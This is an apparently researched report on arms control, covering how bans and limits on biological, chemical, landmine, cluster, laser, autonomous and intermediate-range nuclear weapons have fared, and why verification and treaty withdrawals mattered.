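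President Nixon gave up America's biological weapons in November 1969, before there was a treaty. He also promised never to be the first to use lethal chemical weapons. His advisers thought germ weapons were slow and unpredictable, and that nuclear weapons already deterred attacks. They also worried that American research would show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. Joy later applied the same reasoning to nanotechnology. The United States had destroyed its biological weapons by 1973. It could accept a treaty without inspectors partly because it no longer wanted these weapons, regardless of what the Soviet Union did.

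The Soviet Union signed the treaty in 1972 and soon began to greatly expand its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place in an ostensibly civilian organization called Biopreparat. By some estimates the programme employed about 60,000 people at its height, and its scientists worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox.

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The American government suspected the truth but never filed a formal complaint with the Security Council. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist at Biopreparat, defected to Britain and described the Soviet biological weapons programme. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged it in 1992. American scientists who then visited the city found that most of the victims had been in a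 narrow strip downwind of the laboratory on a single day.

One of the treaty's three official custodians violated it for about twenty years, and other governments learned the details from an accident and a defector. It is unclear whether inspectors would have done better. The best evidence comes from Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, where United Nations inspectors had more access than any country would normally accept. They still needed four years to make Iraq admit to an offensive biological programme. Their breakthrough came from trade records, which showed that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of the nutrients used to grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals could need.

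Members of the biological weapons treaty spent six years negotiating a system of inspections. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would expose the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories without catching cheats. The Iraqi case only partly supports the claim about cheats, since inspectors did catch Iraq cheating, though slowly. Even slow inspections might have made it riskier for the Soviet Union to run such a large programme for two decades.

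The ban may still have helped. *Biological Weapons Convention*, a page from the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs, credits it with creating a strong norm against the weapons, and no army is known to have used them on a large scale since Japan did in China during the Second World War. But that could also be because the weapons are unpredictable. Without verification, the ban seems to have worked mainly on governments that had little wish to cheat, since the others had little reason to worry about getting caught.

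### 72,304 tonnes

Outsiders could measure the results of the chemical treaty. Its members declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents, and OPCW (2025) reports that its inspectors had verified the destruction of the entire amount by 2023. Russia and the United States owned more than nine-tenths of the total. Both missed the ten-year deadline and a five-year extension, with Russia finishing in 2017 and the United States in July 2023. Because inspectors were at the sites, each country could see that the other was late rather than cheating.

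The total includes only what governments declared. Syria joined the treaty in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes, which other countries helped to remove and destroy. But attacks continued, including one with sarin on the town of Khan Shaykhun in 2017 and one with chlorine on Douma in 2018. International investigators blamed the Syrian government for both. The treaty's schedules do not list chlorine, because waterworks everywhere use it.

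The government of Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, and its successor has cooperated with inspectors. In August 2026 the inspectors oversaw the destruction of 42 more chemical munitions from Assad's programme, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*. Assad had supposedly given up all his chemical weapons more than a decade earlier. Inspectors therefore removed most of a large arsenal, which Assad's government or the Islamic State group might otherwise have used, but they could not find everything the government hid.

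Small amounts are even harder to find. An assassin needs only a tiny dose, which a system that monitors factories by the tonne is unlikely to detect. In March 2018, less than six months after Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile, Russian agents used a Novichok to poison Sergei Skripal, a former spy, in the English city of Salisbury. He survived, but Dawn Sturgess, a local woman, died after coming into contact with the poison. A Novichok also nearly killed the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2020. He died in a Russian prison in 2024. Ukraine (2026) noted in a statement to the OPCW that Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden had concluded that he was poisoned there with epibatidine, a toxin first found in a South American frog and not listed in any schedule. Russia denies responsibility for all these poisonings.

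### Tear gas in Ukraine

The largest current dispute concerns CS, the most common tear gas. The treaty allows police to use it but bans armies from using it as a method of warfare. The treaty states the military ban separately because governments had disagreed about it. American forces used thousands of tonnes of CS in Vietnam, partly to drive enemy soldiers out of tunnels and bunkers, and the United States maintained that the 1925 protocol did not cover tear gas.

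According to Western intelligence reports, Russian troops now use it in much the same way, to force Ukrainian soldiers out of their trenches and into the open. The evidence has built up slowly:

- In May 2024 the OPCW called the accusations that both sides were making "insufficiently substantiated", according to Chemistry World's *OPCW confirms Russia likely used riot control agent CS gas in Ukraine*. The United States had just accused Russia of using CS and chloropicrin, a more dangerous choking agent.
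- In November 2024 OPCW (2024) reported that two laboratories had found CS in a grenade and in soil from a Ukrainian trench. Two more reports, in February and June 2025, also found it.
- In November 2026 Ukraine published its own investigation of the first of these attacks. Investigators had found a video on a pro-Russian channel that showed a drone dropping the grenade, as Slovo i Dilo's *Россию уличили в применении слезоточивого газа против украинских военных* (2026) recounts. They traced this type of grenade to a Russian state factory, according to UNN's *Ukraine has submitted to the States Parties to the Convention the results*.

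Ukraine counts more than 14,000 attacks with such munitions since 2022 and says soldiers needed medical care after about 3,000 of them. Nobody has independently checked most of these cases. The OPCW did not say who had used the grenades it tested, and its staff said their mandate "was never to look at where the grenades came from" (quoted in Arms Control Today's *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine*). Russia denies the accusations and says Ukraine itself uses banned chemicals (TASS's *Russia says OPCW smear campaign against it has no basis*).

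The treaty's exception for police use has made its ban on tear gas in war much harder to enforce. Russia may legally make and store CS grenades for its police, so an inspector who found a warehouse of them would have no violation to report. The breach occurs only when a soldier uses one, and investigators then have to collect evidence at the front. A total ban on tear gas would have been easier to enforce, but few governments would have signed it.

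### Why did armies hold back?

Most wars since 1918 have not involved poison gas. Researchers have variously attributed this to the treaties, the taboo described by Richard Price, fear of retaliation and the limited military value of gas.

| War | Had the side with gas accepted a ban? | Could its enemy reply in kind? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy in Ethiopia, 1935–36 | Yes | No | Italy used mustard gas |
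| Japan in China, 1937–45 | No, it had signed but not ratified | Hardly | Japan used several gases |
| Germany and the Allies in Europe, 1939–45 | Yes, except the United States | Yes | Almost no gas in battle |
| Iraq and Iran, 1983–88 | Yes | Hardly | Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents |
| Syria's civil war, 2013–18 | Yes, more fully from late 2013 | Hardly | The government used sarin and chlorine |

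Fear of retaliation fits this pattern best. Italy and Iraq had both accepted the protocol but used gas against enemies that could do little to retaliate. In Europe, where both sides had large stocks, neither used them.

But an army that can't retaliate usually also lacks gas masks and protective suits, which makes gas much more effective against it. Limited military value therefore predicts nearly the same pattern. Lamberth and Scharre give this explanation the most weight. They observe that nuclear weapons are far more horrible than chemical ones, yet the states that have them won't give them up because nothing else has the same political effect. They conclude that arms control most often succeeds with weapons that are not especially valuable.

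The effect of the taboo is harder to isolate. Abhorrence of gas can't explain Germany's restraint on the battlefield, because the Nazi government murdered millions of people with gas in its camps. The American war against Japan is a better test. By early 1945 Japan had little ability to retaliate, its soldiers were fighting from caves where gas would have been effective, and the United States hadn't ratified the protocol. The United States still didn't use gas, which President Roosevelt had publicly condemned. But fear of retaliation may also have deterred it, since Germany could have used gas against America's allies until May. The taboo probably made using gas politically harder, but American planners later studied using it in an invasion of Japan, and the war ended before anyone learned whether the taboo would have stopped them.

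The treaties did less to stop determined governments than either of these pressures did. They put in writing the "no gas" limit that Schelling thought enemies could recognize without talking, and they gave other countries grounds to object. The 1993 treaty helped most clearly with destroying stockpiles, although the United States and the Soviet Union had already agreed in 1990, as the Cold War ended, to destroy most of their chemical weapons. The treaty brought in other countries and provided neutral inspectors.

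The retaliation theory poorly explains Russia's use of tear gas in Ukraine. Any country with a police force can get tear gas, so Ukraine could reply in kind, and Russia says Ukraine does. The weapon's military value is a better explanation. A drone can drop a cheap tear gas grenade into a trench with great precision, and soldiers who run out are easy to shoot.

### Have the violations destroyed the norm?

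The British government said in November 2026 that the norm against chemical weapons was under greater pressure than at any time since countries signed the treaty banning them. It also said it was concerned about reports of chemical attacks in Sudan. A month earlier, it had warned that if violations go unanswered, other governments and armed groups will feel free to copy them.

Violators do face some consequences. In the same month, 34 countries and the European Union called on Russia to stop using tear gas in the war (The Straits Times' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use*). Russia also failed again to win back its seat on the OPCW's governing council, receiving 46 votes to Poland's 117 and Estonia's 111 (TASS's *Russia remains without seat in OPCW Executive Council after losing vote*). It had received 65 votes in 2023, when it lost the seat. These votes are an imperfect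 measure of the norm's strength, because many governments oppose Russia over the invasion itself. Russia had already lost its seat on the council of the United Nations' aviation agency in 2022.

Before 1993, many governments openly reserved the right to retaliate with chemical weapons. No government now defends their use as a right. When Britain imposed sanctions in October 2024, it noted that Russian troops had openly admitted to using chemical weapons. The Russian government still denied it, which suggests that the norm affects what Russian diplomats say more than what soldiers at the front do.

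## What happened when states banned landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers?

Governments have tried both restricting landmines and banning them. In May 1996 they tightened a United Nations agreement on how armies may use mines. In December 1997, 122 countries signed a treaty in Ottawa that completely banned anti-personnel mines, the kind that a person sets off. Both agreements are still in force, so their results can be compared.

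### Timers, fences and a flat prohibition

The 1996 rules are a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty to which governments attach separate agreements on particular weapons. According to the UN disarmament office's page *CCW Amended Protocol II*, every anti-personnel mine must be detectable with common equipment. Mines dropped from aircraft or fired from artillery must also self-destruct, with a backup that disables them if that fails.

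Under the technical annex, no more than 10% of these scattered mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one in a thousand may still work after 120 days. An army that scattered 10,000 mines could therefore lawfully leave 1,000 on the ground after 30 days and ten still working after 120 days. Soldiers may still lay long-lasting mines by hand if they fence, mark and guard the area.

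These rules let an army keep the weapon while reducing the danger to civilians, but outsiders can't easily check compliance. A farmer who finds a mine doesn't know whether its timer works, and an army that retreats leaves its fences unguarded. The definition was also weak, since it covered only mines "primarily designed" for a person to set off, and a manufacturer could claim that a mine had another main purpose.

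The Ottawa treaty dropped the word "primarily" from the definition of an anti-personnel mine. Its members promise "never under any circumstances" to use, make, acquire, stockpile or transfer these mines. They have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear their minefields, though they can ask for more time for clearance. The treaty still leaves some mines legal. Canada's version of the definition, published by Justice Canada, excludes mines meant for vehicles, even if they carry a device that explodes when somebody tampers with them. Members may also keep some anti-personnel mines for training, and 62 of them did in 2025.

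Governments could not have agreed on this ban within the CCW, where every member has to consent. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) recounts how Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, avoided that requirement. In October 1996 he invited governments to return to Ottawa fourteen months later and sign a finished treaty, whether or not the main military powers came.

| | 1996 protocol | 1997 ban |
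|---|---|---|
| Members | Just over 100 | 162 |
| United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan | All members | None are members |
| Use of anti-personnel mines | Allowed under conditions | Banned |
| Stockpiles | No general duty to destroy | More than 55 million mines destroyed |
| Minefields after a war | Clear them, or fence and guard them | Clear them within ten years |

More states joined the ban, but the governments with the largest arsenals joined the protocol, and those that accepted only its weaker rules have not always followed them. Russia, for example, belongs to the protocol but has used mines on a vast scale in Ukraine. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2025) describes Russian troops modifying commercial drones to scatter mines in and around the city of Kherson, where they killed dozens of civilians.

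### Did fewer people die?

The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, the coalition that pressed for the treaty, counts casualties from mines and other explosives left over from war. It recorded about 9,200 in 1999 and fewer than 3,500 in 2013, but the annual total has since risen. According to The Insider, a Russian news site, casualties fell from 7,093 in 2020 to about 4,700 in 2022, then climbed to 6,929 in 2025. Common Dreams' *'Truly Barbaric'* reports 165,724 casualties from 1999 to 2024, or about 6,400 a year, slightly fewer than in 2025.

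These totals are a poor measure of the ban's effect because they include casualties from unexploded shells and homemade mines. *Landmine Monitor 2025*, the campaign's annual report, attributes 1,540 of the 6,279 casualties in 2024 to factory-made anti-personnel mines and 2,077 to homemade ones. The treaty also bans its members from using homemade mines, but armed groups, which can't join the treaty, lay most of them. In 2025 just over half of the casualties were in Myanmar and Syria, neither of which is a member.

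Homemade bombs account for only part of the increase. Casualties from factory-made anti-personnel mines tripled between 2020 and 2024, reaching their highest level since 2011.

The destroyed stockpiles are better evidence that the treaty worked, because those mines can no longer injure anyone. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that 32 members have cleared all their known minefields, most recently Croatia. Global Rift counts 99 countries with mined land in 1999 and 57 in 2024. The campaign's 2026 report, as summarised in The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026), lists at least 65 countries with suspected or confirmed contamination, so part of the apparent decline may depend on what researchers count.

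Some countries outside the Mine Ban Treaty also changed their behaviour. More than 50 countries once made anti-personnel mines, and by 2025 only 12 were still making them or keeping the option open. But the United States stopped exporting them in 1992, five years before the treaty, so the treaty can't have caused that decision. In 2022 President Biden promised not to transfer them or help others use them outside the Korean Peninsula, but in late 2024 his government sent them to Ukraine. Myanmar's army has used them every year since the International Campaign to Ban Landmines began reporting in 1999. The stigma against mines seems to have restrained governments mainly when they had little need for them.

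### Five countries leave

Until 2025 no country had left the Ottawa treaty. Then five did, all of them close to Russia.

| Country | Gave notice in 2025 on | Left the treaty on |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania | 27 June | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 10 July | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 20 August | 20 February 2026 |

In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states said that the threat from Russia and Belarus had grown and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice". Lithuania's parliamentary speaker, Saulius Skvernelis, said that the enemy "is not bound by any conventions" (TRT World, *Poland, Baltics signal intent to withdraw from landmines treaty*).

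Before Latvia, Estonia and Finland decided to leave the Mine Ban Treaty, their military leaders had questioned the need for anti-personnel mines or for withdrawal. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) quotes Latvia's commander, Leonīds Kalniņš, as saying in January 2024 that mines did little against armoured troops and that guarding minefields around the clock would take too many people. Estonia's commander told a parliamentary committee in December 2024 that the country had no current need to leave the treaty. The Finnish military had said in 2022 that it did not consider anti-personnel mines critical.

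The treaty's defenders therefore suspect that politics drove the decision. Tamar Gabelnick, who directs the campaign, said the governments wanted to show voters they were doing something, and asked how mines could stop drones. But the fighting had also changed. When the United States sent mines to Ukraine in November 2024, its defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, said Russian attacks now began with soldiers on foot rather than armoured vehicles. Anti-personnel mines are more useful against such attacks than against those Kalniņš described.

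In UNN's *Poland officially withdraws from the Ottawa Convention*, Polish member of parliament Joanna Kluzik-Rostkowska credits almost three million Ukrainian anti-personnel mines with slowing the invasion in 2022. If she is right, Ukraine broke the treaty on an enormous scale. The campaign's researchers found growing signs of Ukrainian use in 2024 and 2025 but could not establish how much. They do not report anything close to three million mines, so her figure is weak evidence of how well mines work.

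The exit clause helps explain the timing of the withdrawals. A member must give six months' notice, and if it is at war when the six months end, it stays bound until the war is over. The drafters wanted to stop governments from abandoning the ban just when it mattered. But the clause also gives any government that fears an invasion a reason to leave before a war starts.

Ukraine had missed that chance. In July 2025 it told the United Nations that it was suspending the treaty until the end of the war, which the treaty does not allow. Its lawyers cited a general rule that a fundamental change of circumstances can release a country from a treaty. They argued that Ukraine had joined relying on Russia's 1994 promise not to attack it. The campaign replies that this rule does not apply in armed conflict, and that the drafters meant the words "under any circumstances" to include wars. The campaign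 probably has the better legal argument, but that argument has not changed what Ukraine does. Human Rights Watch reports that Ukraine has since made, acquired and used new anti-personnel mines, including types that drones can drop.

Most of the countries that left also plan to make or buy mines. Poland plans to buy almost 15 million anti-personnel mines from domestic manufacturers, according to The National. That is more than a quarter of the number that members have destroyed under the treaty. Prime Minister Donald Tusk said Poland would be able to mine its eastern border within 48 hours, Reuters reported. Finland intends to start producing a million mines in 2028. Latvia and Lithuania have also said they intend to develop or acquire mines, while Estonia's defence minister said in March 2025 that his country had no plans to use them.

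No other member has left, and Lebanon joined during a conflict. The five withdrawals are still serious because these governments had supported the ban for years and condemned Russia for using mines, yet left when they no longer felt safe.

### How small a bomb, and how many?

A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that opens in the air and scatters smaller explosives, called submunitions, over a wide area. Some fail to explode and lie on the ground like landmines. In 2008 governments again agreed on a treaty outside the CCW, the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which prohibits its members from using, making, stockpiling or transferring these weapons.

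The convention covers weapons that release explosive submunitions weighing less than 20 kilograms each. It leaves out those that dispense only smoke or flares, those meant purely for air defence, and those designed to produce electrical or electronic effects. It also exempts any weapon that meets all of these conditions:

- it contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions;
- each one weighs more than four kilograms;
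- each one is designed to find and attack a single target;
- each one has an electronic mechanism to destroy itself;
- each one has an electronic feature that makes it harmless if that mechanism fails.

Germany's SMArt 155 artillery shell meets the conditions for exemption from the cluster munitions ban. It releases two submunitions that come down by parachute and search for an armoured vehicle. France and Sweden make a similar shell called BONUS. The conditions exempted weapons that European armies had already bought, so critics had reason to suspect a loophole.

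The Israeli M85 submunition, which the convention bans, provides the strongest evidence that the conditions were sound. It has a self-destruct mechanism, and its supporters put the failure rate at about 1%. After Israel used it in Lebanon in 2006, researchers estimated from what they found on the ground that the real rate was nearer 10%. One type of shell carries 49 M85s, so at that rate 100 shells would leave about 490 unexploded submunitions. If the submunitions in a shell carrying only two failed just as often, 100 shells would leave 20. The limit on number therefore protects civilians even when the electronics fail more often than claimed.

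The ban on cluster munitions also covers more sophisticated weapons. The American CBU-105 bomb releases 40 small warheads that use sensors to find vehicles and are supposed to destroy or disable themselves if they find none. A Saudi-led coalition used it in Yemen from 2015, and investigators found warheads that had neither destroyed nor disabled themselves. A rule that required only sensors and a self-destruct mechanism would have allowed this bomb.

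Inspectors can check the four-kilogram and ten-submunition thresholds by weighing and counting, without trusting the manufacturer's test results. The exact numbers don't follow from any humanitarian principle, and eleven heavy submunitions might be safer than nine badly made ones. Article 21 of the convention is a better candidate for a loophole, because it lets members fight alongside non-member allies that still use cluster munitions.

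In 2011 the United States and others proposed a narrower rule, a CCW protocol that would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980 but allowed many newer ones that met a technical standard. It would have covered large stockpiles belonging to countries that had refused to join the 2008 ban. About 50 governments opposed it, largely because they feared it would make the newer weapons look legitimate, and the talks collapsed. The protocol's rejection left countries outside the 2008 ban free to keep their oldest and least reliable cluster munitions.

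Members of the Convention on Cluster Munitions finished destroying their declared stocks in 2023, a total of roughly 1.5 million weapons containing 179 million submunitions. Russia, Ukraine and the United States never joined. Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions since 2022, and the United States began supplying them to Ukraine in 2023.

Lithuania became the first country to leave the convention. Its parliament voted to withdraw in July 2024, and the withdrawal took effect on 6 March 2025. Lithuania said it needed every available means of defence against Russia, although it had never owned any cluster munitions. Its departure put no weapons into service, but it showed that a European democracy could leave such a treaty with few consequences. Twelve days after the withdrawal took effect, the four defence ministers recommended leaving the landmine treaty.

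### A weapon that armies had barely built

Governments banned landmines and cluster munitions after both had killed civilians for decades, but they banned blinding lasers before those weapons had caused comparable harm. Sweden and Switzerland raised the issue in 1986, when most governments regarded the weapons as science fiction. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, compared them with the gas that had blinded soldiers in the First World War. In early 1995 manufacturers advertised two laser weapons that could be used against people's eyes. That year the United States cancelled its own research programme, and in October members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) adopted a protocol banning blinding lasers.

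The ban is narrow. It prohibits the use and transfer of lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness to the naked eye, or to an eye with ordinary glasses. It does not prohibit making or storing them. Armies may still:

- dazzle people temporarily;
- use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs;
- attack cameras, gunsights and other optical equipment, even if somebody looking through them goes blind;
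- burn drones and missiles out of the sky.

The rule on blinding lasers, like the rule on poison gas, depends on purpose, so a laser built to destroy drones remains legal even though it can also destroy an eye. Its users must still take all feasible precautions against blinding people.

No army is known to have used the banned blinding lasers on a large scale. Campaigners against autonomous weapons often cite this as proof that governments can ban a weapon before anyone uses it. The law professor Rebecca Crootof disputed the comparison in 2015, arguing that blinding lasers were unusually easy to give up because armies had other ways to disable soldiers and the ban still allowed nearly every useful laser. Project Ploughshares, a Canadian disarmament group, cites work by the political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer, who point out that the ban rested on one specific argument, that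 the lasers caused soldiers unnecessary suffering. It's harder to find a single argument like that for banning a whole field of technology.

An older ban supports the sceptics. In 1899 governments agreed not to drop explosives from balloons for five years, because the bombs were too inaccurate. By 1907 aircraft had improved, and several of the major powers refused to renew the ban and were bombing one another's cities within a decade.

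Defenders of early bans reply that even a limited rule gives later negotiators something to build on. In 1868 nineteen governments banned small exploding bullets. Britain later made "dum-dum" bullets, which expanded in the body without exploding, and claimed that the ban did not cover them. Other governments cited the 1868 agreement when they argued for banning expanding bullets, which they did in 1899, and Britain had accepted the new rule by 1907. The blinding laser ban could help in the same way if negotiators treat its principles as a precedent, but it is much weaker evidence about whether governments will give up a weapon they want.

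### Three proposals for autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon uses data from its sensors to select and attack targets without a person choosing each target. A drone that steers itself is not an autonomous weapon if a soldier watches through its camera and decides when to fire. A landmine, which explodes under whoever steps on it, is arguably a very simple autonomous weapon.

Supporters of a total ban argue that people should never let a machine decide to kill. A person who launches an autonomous weapon may know what kind of target it will look for but not whom it will hit or when. A soldier can surrender in seconds with a gesture that software fails to recognize. If the weapon kills the soldier, it may be hard to hold anyone responsible. A total ban would also avoid arguments about which models are acceptable.

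A ban on autonomous weapons would have to cover or exempt the automatic guns that warships have used against incoming missiles for decades. Lena Trabucco, writing for the Hoover Institution, lists four obstacles to regulating autonomous weapons: governments disagree about the definition, civilian software can be turned to military use, rivals fear falling behind, and algorithms leave few physical traces. The philosopher Maciej Zając examined the forty or so countries that had endorsed a ban and found only two real military powers among them, Pakistan and China. China endorsed a ban only on using such weapons and was developing them at the time.

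Many campaigners now want a narrower ban. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) calls for a treaty to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The ICRC would ban those that target people directly and those whose effects nobody can predict. For the others, it proposes limiting what they may attack, where, and for how long, and requiring a reliable way to switch them off.

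The ICRC's distinction between targeting people and targeting equipment resembles the Ottawa treaty's distinction between anti-personnel and anti-vehicle mines. It would be much harder to check, because a software update might be enough to make a tank-hunting drone attack soldiers too, whereas a mine set off by a footstep is physically different from one that needs the weight of a tank.

Zając (2022), in *Beyond Deadlock*, opposes a total ban on autonomous weapons but proposes several partial ones. He would permanently forbid autonomous weapons from carrying nuclear warheads and keep armed groups from having autonomous weapons at all. He would also impose renewable moratoria on weapons that target people, on very small weapons that terrorists could smuggle, and on weapons that change their own behaviour by learning in combat. He prefers moratoria because nobody knows whether machines will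 eventually be able to comply with the laws of war. In his view, campaigners who hold out for a total ban are blocking these easier measures.

The history of landmines is evidence against that last point. Campaigners who refused to settle for the 1996 protocol won a full ban the next year. But they did so without the largest military powers, and armies could replace mines more easily than autonomous weapons, if those weapons prove as useful as their developers expect. Zając also admits that violations of a moratorium on learning in combat would be difficult to detect.

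The United States, Russia and Israel take a third position, that the existing laws of war are enough and no new prohibition is necessary, according to a Reuters report cited by the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. Those laws forbid attacks that fail to distinguish soldiers from civilians, whatever weapon an army uses, and they require many governments to review new weapons before using them. Rules based on a weapon's effects do not need to define autonomy, and they can allow a machine that makes fewer mistakes than a frightened soldier. The weakness of this approach is that each government reviews its own weapons, usually in secret, and has an incentive to approve the ones it has paid for.

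### "Develop", not "negotiate"

These disagreements peaked at a conference of the CCW's members in Geneva in November 2026. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed negotiating a protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and restrict others. About 100 countries supported binding rules. The United States and Russia opposed them, and because the CCW works by consensus, either could block the proposal.

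Early on 21 November, after a night of argument, the delegates agreed that government experts would spend the next two years preparing an international instrument. Some had objected to the word "negotiate", so the text uses "develop" instead, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The decision left the main questions open:

- whether the rules will be legally binding;
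- which weapons, if any, they will prohibit;
- what limits will apply to the weapons that remain legal.

The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Both reactions are reasonable, because governments had discussed the subject for more than a decade without agreeing to write anything, but the UN secretary-general had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026, and armies are already using increasingly autonomous weapons in Ukraine and elsewhere.

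Some observers suggest moving negotiations outside the CCW if its consensus rule continues to block a treaty, as Axworthy did with landmines. Many countries would take part, since 163 backed a call for negotiations at the United Nations in October. They could write a stricter treaty without American or Russian consent, but it would not bind the United States or Russia unless they joined. Neither country has joined the landmine ban in the 29 years since it was signed in Ottawa.

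## Have bans on whole classes of weapons held better than numerical limits?

The United States and Russia have tried both kinds of rule on their nuclear missiles. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned one class of missile outright, while New START, signed in 2010, limited the numbers of several others. The ban lasted 31 years, until the United States withdrew in August 2019 over a Russian violation. The limits lasted only 15 years, until February 2026, but that was their full term. The INF Treaty had no end date, whereas New START was to run for ten years with one possible extension of five, as Russia Matters' *Is There Life After New START?* (2026) explains.

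### From three hundred missiles to none

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach all of western Europe. NATO responded in 1979 with a plan to station 572 American missiles there while seeking a treaty to limit both sides. President Reagan wanted a proposal he could express in one sentence. Richard Perle, a Pentagon official, proposed that the United States cancel its deployment if the Soviet Union scrapped its missiles. According to Gottemoeller, in *LOOKING BACK*, Perle expected the Soviet Union to refuse. The Soviet Union did refuse, because it would have given up existing missiles in exchange for ones the Americans had not yet deployed.

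The two sides then spent years discussing numbers, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty [INF Treaty]*. The Soviet Union suggested a ceiling of 300 missiles and aircraft for each side. The United States later proposed 140 launchers each in Europe. In October 1986 they settled on 100 warheads each worldwide, with none in Europe, and the following July Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev accepted zero. The treaty banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whatever warhead they carried. The extreme opening demand had succeeded, but it took six years, the arrival of American missiles in Europe and a new Soviet leader.

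Japan and China had pressed for zero because the last hundred Soviet warheads would have been in Asia. Their diplomats pointed out that mobile missiles could easily return to Europe, and that zero "was easier to verify than some finite number", as the negotiator Edward Rowny recalled in an oral history for the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers. Finding a single missile is enough to show that a ban has been violated, whereas checking a limit of 100 requires inspectors to count every missile, including any that are hidden, without counting any twice.

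Suppose a country secretly keeps 20 illegal missiles, and its rival has a 5% chance of spotting any particular one. Under a ban, the rival has a 64% chance of spotting at least one, and a single sighting proves a violation. If a treaty instead allows 100 missiles, the country has 120, and the rival will spot about six but can't tell whether they are among the legal hundred. A ban also ends legal flight tests and training, so a crew that practises with a forbidden missile may give it away.

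A total ban can also make inspections less dangerous for the country that accepts them. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that monitoring has to reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing weaknesses an enemy could exploit. They find that this trade-off blocked agreements with Iraq after the Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and during the Cold War. Inspectors who count working missiles also learn where they are, which would help an enemy target them. Once a country has destroyed a whole class of missile, inspections of its former bases reveal much less.

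The INF Treaty did not completely avoid the problem. A Soviet factory at Votkinsk still made a legal long-range missile with a stage that looked like part of an SS-20, so American inspectors could watch the factory's gates for up to 13 years. By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles. Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* puts the American share at 846 and the Soviet share at 1,846.

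### How Russia and the United States left the ban

The INF Treaty's inspections ended in 2001, as its drafters had planned. Meanwhile, countries outside the treaty were building the missiles it prohibited. By 2017 six states had intermediate-range ballistic missiles (Anderson and Nelson 2019, *The INF Treaty*). President Putin complained in 2007 that only Russia and the United States were barred from having them. The two governments invited other countries to join the ban, but China and the rest were not interested. Russia then secretly developed and tested a ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729.

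Rose Gottemoeller, by then a senior State Department official, raised the missile with her Russian counterparts more than 20 times between 2013 and 2016. At first they would not acknowledge that it existed, but later they admitted that it did and said it could not fly more than 500 kilometres. The two sides then disagreed only about whether the missile belonged to the banned class, so even a ban can leave room for dispute about what it covers. An article in The Moscow Times (2018) proposed that Russia show the missile to American experts, who could judge its range partly from the size of its fuel tank.

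In The Foreign Service Journal (2020), Gottemoeller said that without inspections the treaty had been "vulnerable to violation". But inspections might not have helped much. They had covered declared and formerly declared sites, so Russia could have developed a new missile elsewhere. The United States detected the missile anyway, but could not make Russia give it up.

Anderson and Nelson think the INF Treaty's rigidity contributed to its end, and they recommend that future agreements have better ways to review terms and settle disputes. A more flexible treaty might have allowed Russia a few missiles to balance China's. But it would have required counting missiles, and a total ban had been attractive because it made counting unnecessary. Sixteen days after the treaty ended, the United States flight-tested a ground-launched cruise missile that the treaty would have prohibited. In November 2024,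 Russia fired a new intermediate-range ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro.

### A limit of 1,550

New START limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. To keep track of them, the two countries exchanged more than 25,000 notifications of weapon movements and inspected each other's bases, according to NPR's *For the first time in decades* (2026). They also had to agree on how to count warheads. Each bomber counted as one warhead no matter how many it could carry, so a country could legally have more than 1,550 ready for use.

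Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed (Los Angeles Times, *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed*, 2026). In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty. Both governments said they would still keep to its limits, but neither could inspect the other.

In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the limits for a year after the treaty expired. Liang (2026) writes in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that President Trump called this a good idea, but his government never formally replied. Six days after the treaty expired, Russia's foreign minister said his country would stay within the limits as long as the United States did.

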